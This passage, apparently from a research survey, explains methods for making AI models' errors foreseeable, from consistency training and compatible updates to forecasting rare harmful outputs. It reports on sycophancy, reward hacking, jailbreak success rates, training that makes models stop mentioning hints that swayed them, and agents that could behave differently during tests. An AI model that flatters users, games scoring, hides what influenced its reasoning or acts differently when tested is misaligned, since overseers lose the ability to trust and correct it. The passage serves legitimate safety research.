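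Marx and colleagues then measured multiplicity in eight datasets about criminal defendants and released prisoners in the United States, where the best linear classifiers were wrong about a third of the time. On data about the COMPAS risk score, one model was only one percentage point less accurate than the best but changed the prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that tolerance gave a different prediction, a share that ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. When the researchers used fairness between ethnic groups as a tie-breaker on the COMPAS data, 102 models were still nearly tied, which left room to select for another goal as well.

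For some simple types of model, software can list the whole Rashomon set. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) worked with a set of about 2 million decision trees. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives a formula in which the size of the set approaches Bᴺ for N records, where B grows with the tolerance up to a maximum of 2. If B is 1.05 and there are 1,000 records, the set would contain about 10²¹ models.

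For neural networks, researchers can only search for members of the set, as *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains, and a partial search underestimates how much the members vary. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues' exact method found that 44% of people were affected, while varying the settings of a standard algorithm found only 10%. But even a large set may contain no model with a simple error boundary, because its members could all fail in different but equally scattered ways.

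### Where the argument weakens

A model that is close to perfect leaves fewer cases to rearrange. Two models can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so Marx and colleagues bound the disagreement between the best model, with error rate R, and any other in the set:

disagreement ≤ 2R + ε

For the COMPAS model, which was wrong 32.7% of the time, the limit at a tolerance of one point is 66%. For a model with a 1% error rate and a tolerance of 0.1 points, it is 2.1%. The limit is at least twice the error rate, so even two very accurate models could still fail on entirely different inputs. High accuracy leaves a developer fewer errors to move somewhere more recognisable, but the limit doesn't rule out moving all of them.

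Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that simple models usually match the accuracy of complex ones when the outcome is partly random. Noise makes complicated models generalise badly, so analysts turn to simpler types of model, a larger share of which perform almost as well as the best. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, whose results the power engineers could understand and help correct. Rudin adds that the effect may be weaker where the input determines the answer, and counts image recognition and language among such problems.

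When outcomes are noisy, a simple model may give up little accuracy compared with a complex one, but the same noise limits how well anyone can foresee its errors. If two people have identical records and only one is arrested again, an observer who sees just those records can't tell which prediction will be wrong.

There may also be less variety to choose from as language models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models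 under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the next-token predictions of larger models with different seeds became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

These results are less damaging than they look. Measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail doesn't show how often they fail on the same questions. On the Colombian benchmark, the best of 15 models scored 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so another model avoided most of the best model's errors, perhaps sometimes by luck. Nobody had tried to shape where these models fail, so their similarity reflects what ordinary training tends to produce. Equally accurate models that fail on different questions may be possible.

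### Training for a simple rule

Instead of hoping that training will happen to produce a simple model, a developer can reward simplicity directly. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, do this with *tree regularisation*. They want a neural network whose predictions a person could work out by hand with a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the patient's breathing rate above 20?" To score a network with weights W, they fit a tree that imitates its predictions, then count how many questions the tree asks on average. This average path length, Ω(W), becomes the penalty, and training minimises

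prediction loss + λ Ω(W)

where λ sets how much simplicity matters.

Standard training adjusts weights by following a gradient, and fitting a tree doesn't provide one. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. It learns from sets of weights, some from recent training rounds and some random, each paired with its true path length. Training of the main network can then follow the gradient of this estimate. In a test on speech data, a training round took just under twice as long as with an ordinary penalty.

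The researchers tested the method on speech sounds and on the outcomes of patients with sepsis or HIV. On two sepsis outcomes, with trees that asked 2 to 10 questions on average, it improved AUROC (here, how well the network ranks patients by risk) by 0.05 to 0.1 over standard ways of simplifying a network. This comparison is only with other simplified networks, although the paper describes the result as simplicity "without sacrificing predictive power". Networks with very short trees were still less accurate. To reach an AUROC of 0.88 at predicting which patients would need a ventilator, the network needed a tree that asked 60 questions on average, too many for a doctor to work through at the bedside. Combining the network with a simpler statistical model reduced this to 28, so how much accuracy is lost by keeping trees short depends partly on the model's design.

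The trees also match only 81% to 93% of the networks' predictions on test data. At the low end, someone who relied on the tree would be wrong about the network's output almost one time in five. A follow-up paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019), allows separate trees for different kinds of case where a single tree fits badly.

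These were small networks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports on larger language models, built by the company Guide Labs, that make their predictions partly through a layer of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels. In comparisons of models with and without this layer over a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. The company's 8-billion-parameter model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in data and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer.

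None of this training aims for a simple boundary between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. A simple decision rule helps an observer predict what the model will answer, but not necessarily whether the answer will be right. For example, anyone can predict the output of a medical model that answers "healthy" for every patient, but to predict its errors they would have to know who is ill.

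A readable rule does help an observer who knows enough to notice that it is wrong. A sepsis specialist who read one of Wu and colleagues' trees saw that it predicted a high risk of death for some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk for some with organ failure, which are obvious cases in which to expect mistakes.

No published method seems to train a model directly for a simple error boundary. The closest methods are from Bansal and colleagues, who train for a team's payoff, and Deshmukh and colleagues, who train for an evaluator's accuracy. Neither method requires a boundary that a person could describe.

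A developer could adapt tree regularisation by fitting the tree to the network's errors instead of its predictions. Path length alone would then be a poor penalty, because if errors are rare and scattered, the best tree may have no splits and always predict success, which gives it the shortest possible path. The penalty would have to include the tree's mistakes in predicting the network's errors as well. The developer would also need errors from examples outside the training data, because a large network may get nearly all of its training examples right.

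### Four ways around the trade-off

Methods that train for foreseeable failure avoid or reduce the cost in four ways.

One way to make errors more predictable without losing accuracy is to choose the more predictable of several equally accurate models, as in the example of models A and D. Consistency training relies on this. If two wordings of a question have the same right answer, a model that treats them alike need not be less accurate than one that doesn't, and an observer can learn more from each answer. The method works only where equally accurate alternatives exist.

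Developers can also train one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for the observer, as in some prover-verifier games. A single model that does both and is penalized for solutions that are hard to check may switch to methods that are easier to check but less accurate. A separate solver can train for correctness alone, so it keeps its accuracy, but the second model's explanation may not faithfully reflect the solution.

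A third approach lets users decide how cautious the model should be. Training a model to abstain whenever its confidence is below 80% sets the same trade-off for everyone. If the model instead outputs its confidence with each answer, each user can set a threshold based on how much harm a wrong answer would do them. The model's capability stays the same, and only users who want more caution get fewer answers. This approach depends on the model's confidence being informative.

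The last approach is to train the observer too. In Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments, agents that trained alongside a learning evaluator earned close to the normal reward, while those with a frozen evaluator earned less. The learning evaluator was software that could keep adjusting to the agent throughout training. Human observers learn more slowly, and the experiments with behavior descriptions and lessons showed that better information about a model's errors doesn't reliably improve people's decisions.

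## Consistency training: the same behaviour across wordings and versions

People who learn where a model fails rely on it to treat similar inputs alike. If rewording a question can flip the answer, a right answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model will get the next wording right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models' average accuracy stays fairly stable when the wording changes, while their answers to individual questions change a good deal. Zhou and colleagues also measured this instability, which total scores hide.

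*Consistency training* penalises a model for behaving differently on inputs that call for the same behaviour, to make its answers to reworded questions easier to predict. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If its success on each wording is independent, a user who has seen it answer a question correctly can still forecast only an 80% chance of success when the question is reworded. If it gives the same answer to every wording, the user can be certain. Accuracy is 80% in both cases, but the user's skill at forecasting repeated questions rises from 0 to 1.

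### The loss and one training step

The basic version needs pairs of inputs with the same right answer, such as two wordings x and x′ of one question. Training minimises

task loss(x) + task loss(x′) + λ D(p, p′)

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers under each wording, D measures how far apart they are, and λ is the weight on agreement. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) tests a method of this kind called PPCL. Its task loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Its D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average.

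Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% under one wording and 40% under another. In one training step, the software runs the model on both wordings and computes the task losses, −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and −ln 0.4 = 0.92, and the divergence, 0.046. It then calculates how each weight in the network affects the total loss and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Reducing the task losses raises both probabilities, while reducing the divergence brings them closer together by raising the 40% and lowering the 70%. If λ is large enough, the divergence affects the 70% more than the task loss does, and the model becomes less likely to answer the first wording correctly.

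Without a task loss, a model can become consistent by giving every question the same answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. After training on a consistency loss alone, it answered "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers then added an accuracy term to prevent this.

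Developers can also make a model less sensitive to wording without a consistency loss. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained models on several wordings of each prompt and merged the gradients to reduce conflicts between them. When all of a model's weights were trained, this nearly halved the variance of its results on each example across wordings, with little drop in overall accuracy.

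### Training a model to ignore a hint

Models often change their answers when the prompt contains a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method for this problem, known as BCT. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo a question and saved its response, which in half the cases included step-by-step reasoning. Next they added a hint towards an answer chosen at random, so that the hint was sometimes right. Then they trained the model to give the saved response to the prompt with the hint, by minimising

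−log (probability of the saved response, given the prompt with the hint)

The saved responses differ from question to question, so the model can't lower this loss by giving every question the same response. The training also doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

The researchers trained the model on 10,000 such pairs, along with 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions to preserve its general behaviour. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured that answer. On tasks that were not in the training data, this increase fell from 23 percentage points to 3 for the kind of hint used in training. For eight other kinds of bias, it fell from 43 points to 27 on average. It fell to 38 for a control model trained on its own responses without hints, so about a third of the improvement on other biases came from further training alone.

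The method barely helped when the bias came from the order of two options. After training, the model changed its choice 49% of the time when the options were swapped, compared with 51% before training. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no text for the model to learn to ignore.

They also connect consistency to foresight by defining an explanation as faithful if it lets people anticipate the model's behavior on other inputs. If a model argues for A, then argues for B after a hint that it doesn't mention, its explanations would mislead anyone trying to predict its behavior.

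Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a second form, activation consistency training (ACT). Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a prompt. ACT minimises

average of ‖h(prompt with hint) − h₀(prompt without hint)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of a frozen copy of the original. The average covers every layer of the network, but only the stretch of text with which both prompts end. BCT thus trains the model's output, while ACT trains the state it is in just before it responds.

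They tested both on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The training questions came from three collections of reasoning and science questions, and each hint stated a preference for a wrong answer. The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and how accurate they were on it without hints.

| Model | Avoids the user's wrong answer: before | ACT | BCT | Accuracy: before | ACT | BCT |
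|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Accuracy changed by less than 3 points in every case, and it rose more often than it fell. Using the model's own responses as targets seems to matter. When the researchers instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy dropped to 66.4%.

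Making the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, had a larger downside. BCT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would reduce this loss.

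### Side effects that later work found

Those results may understate the loss of capability. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that BCT-style training against sycophancy lowered the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points. BCT-style training against jailbreaks left all three scores below 10%.

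They blame the fixed set of saved responses, which can lead a model to memorise surface forms. Their alternative has the model write its own response to the prompt with the hint at every training step. A frozen copy of the model sees the prompt without the hint and scores each token of that response, and training narrows the gap between the two models' probabilities. Across three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the BCT-style method, and gpt-oss-20b stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. The alternative takes more computation because the model has to generate new responses throughout training.

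Consistency training can also remove warnings that an observer could have used. A model that reasons aloud sometimes mentions the hint, which alerts a reader that it may have swayed the answer. BCT penalises such remarks, because the saved response contains none. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that after BCT, the two models they tested mentioned the hint much less often when it had changed their answer to the suggested one. The observer then faces fewer failures, but the remaining ones are harder to spot.

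Their alternative matches how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the hint, and leaves the rest of the response free. If r is the rate with the hint and r₀ the rate without it, each response to the prompt with the hint earns a reward of

−(r − r₀)(T − r)

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if not. With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the hint earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14. On kinds of hint that were not in the training data, this method reduced hint-following at least as well as BCT did, without making the models significantly less likely to mention the hint. On the trained kind, however, it was less effective than BCT, and one of the two models did mention the hint less.

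Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared these methods and a fourth, which matches the model's attention patterns, on two small models. All four reduced the influence of the hint used in training, and accuracy without hints fell by at most 5 points. But correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so a user who knows the answer will find it harder to correct the model. This is unsurprising, since a model can satisfy any of the four objectives by ignoring the hint.

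The improvement also depended on the hint's position. Every hint in training came before the question. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the unwanted effect. A user who had tested such a model only with opinions stated before the question would wrongly expect it to resist an opinion at the end of the prompt.

### Updates that break what users have learned

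An observer's knowledge can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The new version is 98% accurate but makes its errors on exactly those patients, so a doctor who still trusts it on them may make worse decisions than before.

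They tested this with Marvin, the AI in their assembly-line game. After 75 of 150 rounds, its accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The first group's scores improved. The second group had to learn again which objects Marvin got wrong, so they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

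The *compatibility score* of an update is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. An update that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% can score 100%, if it only removes errors, or as little as 81%, if all the new model's errors are on cases the old model got right. Ordinary retraining can score much lower. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, then compared them. When they used logistic regression to predict deaths in hospital, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%.

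To make updates more compatible, they add a term to the training loss L:

L + λ · [1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0] · L

One method multiplies the new model's loss by 1 + λ on every example that the old model got right, so training penalises new errors more than repeated ones. On data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, the first gains in compatibility (the share of the old model's right answers that the new one keeps) came with almost no loss of predictive performance, but high compatibility did reduce it. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence less reliable.

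In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the term *negative flip* for an image that the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong. Their method, focal distillation, trains the new model to match the old one, with more weight on the examples that the old model got right. They also found that using an ensemble of networks as the old model reduces negative flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy.

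Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates that reached more than 60% across various updates and tasks. Flips were more common where the new model was only slightly better. Rates are high for tasks like summarisation, where even a small drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. The paper's remedy is a small add-on trained to make the new model more compatible with the old one. The add-on reduced negative flips on multiple-choice tasks, mostly for updates between models of similar performance.

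In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied real updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296, and after each update the new model failed 17 to 40 of those its predecessor had solved. The old model's low confidence in an answer did not fully explain why correct answers became wrong, and it explained less on harder tasks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor of these changes on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often improved the prediction. A developer who keeps the old model running could use these signals to send it the risky cases, although Sheng and Lu have shown only that this is possible in principle.

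### Erratic and systematic error

Two wordings or two versions may give different answers because the model responds to the difference between them, but a language model can also give different answers to exactly the same prompt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into *bias*, the systematic part, and *variance*, the erratic part. For results that are simply right or wrong, let p be the chance that the model gets a given question right on any one attempt. Then

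1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

error = bias² + variance

A model that always fails a question has an error of 1, all of it bias. One that succeeds 70% of the time has an error of 0.30, of which 0.09 is squared bias and 0.21 is variance. The best possible average Brier score for predicting an event with a 70% chance is also 0.21, so variance measures the part of the error that an observer who has seen only the input cannot foresee.

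Hägele and colleagues used this kind of split for coding tasks, where each test passes or fails, and a related one for multiple-choice questions. They took at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. With Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions tend to be harder, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were similarly accurate but considerably more erratic.

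Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions at every difficulty level, with difficulty measured by how long the largest model reasoned about a question. As model size increased, bias fell at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on the hardest. Larger models' remaining errors were therefore more systematic on easy questions and, if anything, more erratic on hard ones, though the trend for the hardest questions is noisy.

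They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the result is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, an observer could foresee a smaller share of the failures on the long tasks where checking the work takes the most effort. But erratic errors can become a larger share of all errors while becoming less common, and the larger Qwen3 models were less erratic overall than the smaller ones. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the balance may be different now.

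Averaging several attempts reduces variance without training. With o4-mini on difficult science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. Each answer takes several times as much compute, and agents whose actions can't be undone often can't use this method.

### When uniform errors help and when they hide

Consistency training may reduce variance only by turning it into bias. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 40, so its accuracy is 80%. A developer saves one of the model's answers to each question and trains the model to repeat it. The model now always gets about 20 of those 40 questions right and always gets the rest wrong. Its accuracy is still about 80%, but the effect on Brier scores differs greatly from one observer to another.

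| What the observer uses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall error rate | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A record of the model's results on these same questions | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ten new answers to each question, checked for disagreement | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The observer with a record can now foresee every failure. This helps most where the same questions recur, or where the model's consistent errors follow a pattern that extends to new questions. But the observer who looks for disagreement can no longer tell the 20 wrong answers from the 80 right ones. Before training, this observer could have withheld the answers to the 40 unstable questions and almost never passed on a wrong one.

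In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well errors can be detected when a model repeats the same wrong answer, using models that had no special consistency training. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further samples. One common detection method, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

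As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The questions were short and factual, so this result fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models' errors on easy questions are more systematic.

Whether consistency training creates more such errors depends largely on how the model behaves on the prompt that supplies the target. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. BCT and ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 48.5 and 55.2 percentage points. But they increased sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points on average, although the BCT increase varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

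Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle because it takes many forms, while agreeing with the user is a single stable habit that consistency training reinforces. Their sycophantic models often agreed wrongly even without the added hint, so many of the saved responses were already sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues had avoided this problem in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused when asked directly. The methods that train on a model's own selected or revised answers also increased sycophancy in a base model by an average of 19.8 points, but had almost no net effect on the instruction-tuned version.

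When an observer can no longer rely on one model's answers disagreeing with each other, they can check whether a second model disagrees. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this to improve a detector that uses a model's internal activations. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86 with activations from only the model that gave the answer, and between 0.81 and 0.93 when it also used a second model's activations on the same answer.

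## Training a model so that forecasts of its failures come true

Consistency training makes a model's errors easier to predict only indirectly. A developer can also train for predictability directly by having a forecaster estimate how well the model will do, measuring the estimate's error, and adding that error to the training loss. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst have tried this with forecasts of the average reward an agent will earn and of the worst failure among a very large number of inputs.

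### A short test that predicts an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Before using the agent, a developer wants to know how much reward it will earn from different starting situations. Running it many times from each one would show this, but can be slow, expensive or dangerous. The usual alternative is to estimate the reward from records of how other agents behaved. These estimates tend to be very noisy on long tasks, or biased where the new agent does things the records don't cover.

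Deshmukh and colleagues instead train the agent so that its performance is easy to estimate. Their method, evaluation-aware reinforcement learning (EvA-RL), maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for errors in the estimate, which is the objective from the trade-off proof. The estimate comes from a short test, which they compare to a driving test. In most of their experiments, the test starts the agent from five fixed situations. The agent acts for 10 steps from each in simple video games, or for 25 steps in simulated robot control, where a full run lasts 1,000 steps. A small neural network, the evaluator, then predicts the agent's reward from a new starting situation, given the five test situations and the reward the agent earned from each.

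Training begins with ordinary reinforcement learning, because at first the evaluator's predictions are meaningless. During this warm-up, the software records test results and actual rewards, and trains the evaluator on them. After the warm-up, the agent takes the test and does the real task in every round. The software adjusts the evaluator to reduce its errors on recent versions of the agent, then adjusts the agent to earn more reward and to reduce the evaluator's remaining error.

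The agent can reduce that error by behaving more predictably in the real task. It can also change its behaviour in the test so that the results reveal more about the real task, but rewarding this is risky in a model that can recognise tests.

How much reward an agent loses through this training depends on whether the evaluator keeps learning. In three video games, Deshmukh and colleagues trained an evaluator on all the versions of an agent from an ordinary training run, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. As they raised β, the evaluator's error fell, but so did the agent's reward. A frozen evaluator is accurate only about certain kinds of play, and the agent moves towards those even when other kinds would bring more reward. When the evaluator kept learning, the agent lost little reward and the error was generally still low.

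The researchers compared EvA-RL with ordinary agents and three standard estimators on simulated robots. Fitted Q-evaluation learns to predict future reward from records. Per-decision importance sampling reweights recorded steps by how likely the new agent would have been to take the same actions. The doubly robust method combines the two.

| Average error of the estimate | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant |
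|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, fitted Q-evaluation | 29.19 | 62.22 | 46.58 |
| Ordinary agent, importance sampling | 5.28 | 37.33 | 28.38 |
| Ordinary agent, doubly robust | 7.29 | 35.30 | 15.80 |
| EvA-RL agent, learned evaluator | 4.18 | 13.90 | 16.47 |
| **Reward of the EvA-RL agent (ordinary agent = 1)** | 1.052 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The agents lost essentially no reward. EvA-RL's estimates were much better for Reacher, a robot arm, and somewhat better for HalfCheetah, a running robot. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the doubly robust method did slightly better than EvA-RL, but by far less than the uncertainty in either figure. The test added less than 1% to the number of steps the agents took in training.

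These comparisons change both the agent and the estimator, so they don't show whether the agent itself became more predictable. A further experiment helps separate the two effects. The agent had to steer around obstacles to reach a goal, but its test took place in an open field where each step was twice as long. The learned evaluator's average error was 1.65. The best standard estimator's was 2.11 on an ordinary agent and 1.97 on the EvA-RL agent, while fitted Q-evaluation did slightly worse on the EvA-RL agent than on the ordinary one. An observer using a different method would therefore have gained little from the EvA-RL training. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the test and from an evaluator suited to this agent.

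### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

An agent's average reward reveals little about its rarest failures, since a disaster that happens once in a million runs barely changes the average. Testing may also miss them, because a developer might test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst of those prompts will be from a test in which nothing went wrong. They use the fact that a prompt can come close to causing a failure. If a model refuses a harmful request 9,999 times out of 10,000, a single try will almost certainly look safe, but the prompt still has a failure probability p of 0.0001. They turn this probability into a risk score,

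ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and can take any value, so that extending a line never produces an impossible probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. The method ranks the test prompts by score, treats the i-th highest of M as one that a share i/(M + 1) of all prompts would match or exceed, and fits the line to the ten highest. To forecast the worst of n deployment prompts, it reads off the score at which the share is 1/n.

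Suppose a developer tests 999 prompts. The highest score then represents one prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents one in 100. If the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line from −2.5 for the tenth highest to −2.0 for the highest, the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the prompt | Where the figure comes from | Risk score | Probability of failure |
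|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Tenth-highest test score | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Highest test score | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Forecast | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Forecast | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Forecast | −0.5 | 19% |

Every test prompt had less than a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, but the developer should expect the worst of a million prompts to cause one about 20% of the time.

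Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They first measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but some large misses brought the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

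A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by sampling whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also predicted 75% of the cases in which a deployment prompt succeeded more than half the time but no test prompt did.

These experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the deployment prompts. Even a perfect forecast of this kind, like an overall failure rate, doesn't show which prompt will cause the failure.

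### Why the line misses

The forecasts do worse on some real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and for each model the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true figure was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

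Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into three parts:

forecast − actual worst score = noise + curvature − rare kinds

plus a remainder that is small for some distributions of scores but not for others.

The noise comes from fitting a line to a few scores that partly depend on chance. Its distribution is the same for every model except for its scale, which grows with the spread of the model's highest scores. The noise also tends to make forecasts too high. In the main language experiment, the average forecast for 891 prompts would be about right for 2.7 times as many prompts, even if the true scores lay exactly on a line.

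If the highest scores (the *tail*) don't follow a straight line, a straight-line forecast will be off. It will be too high if scores rise more slowly among rarer prompts and too low if they rise faster.

The last part appears when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In the example above, suppose that one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. The test of 999 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one, but a million deployment prompts would include about 20. The forecast would still be 19%, but the true figure would be at least 90%.

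A better forecaster could reduce the noise and allow for some kinds of curvature. But if a model's scores on common prompts carry no information about its scores on a rare kind, no forecaster that sees only common prompts can predict the rare scores. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model through training, which can alter how it responds to each prompt, and so alter both the curvature and the gap between common and rare kinds.

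### Forecast error as the loss

Their method, *forecastability training*, rehearses the forecast many times. In one of their experiments, each training set holds 935 prompts. At every step the software picks 44 of them at random to play the part of the test and lets the other 891 play the part of deployment. It fits the line to the ten highest test scores, extends it, and compares it with the highest deployment scores. The loss is

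Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

where j = 1 is the highest deployment score, j = 2 the next highest, and so on, as far down as the line has to extend beyond the test. The weights wⱼ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. The software then works out how each score affects the loss and adjusts the model to reduce it. A further penalty keeps the model's ordinary behavior close to what it was.

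Drawing a new random split at every step prevents a kind of overfitting, because each prompt is in the test set only some of the time. If the same 44 prompts were always the test set, the model could learn to give those prompts higher scores, which would raise the line without improving forecasts on anything else.

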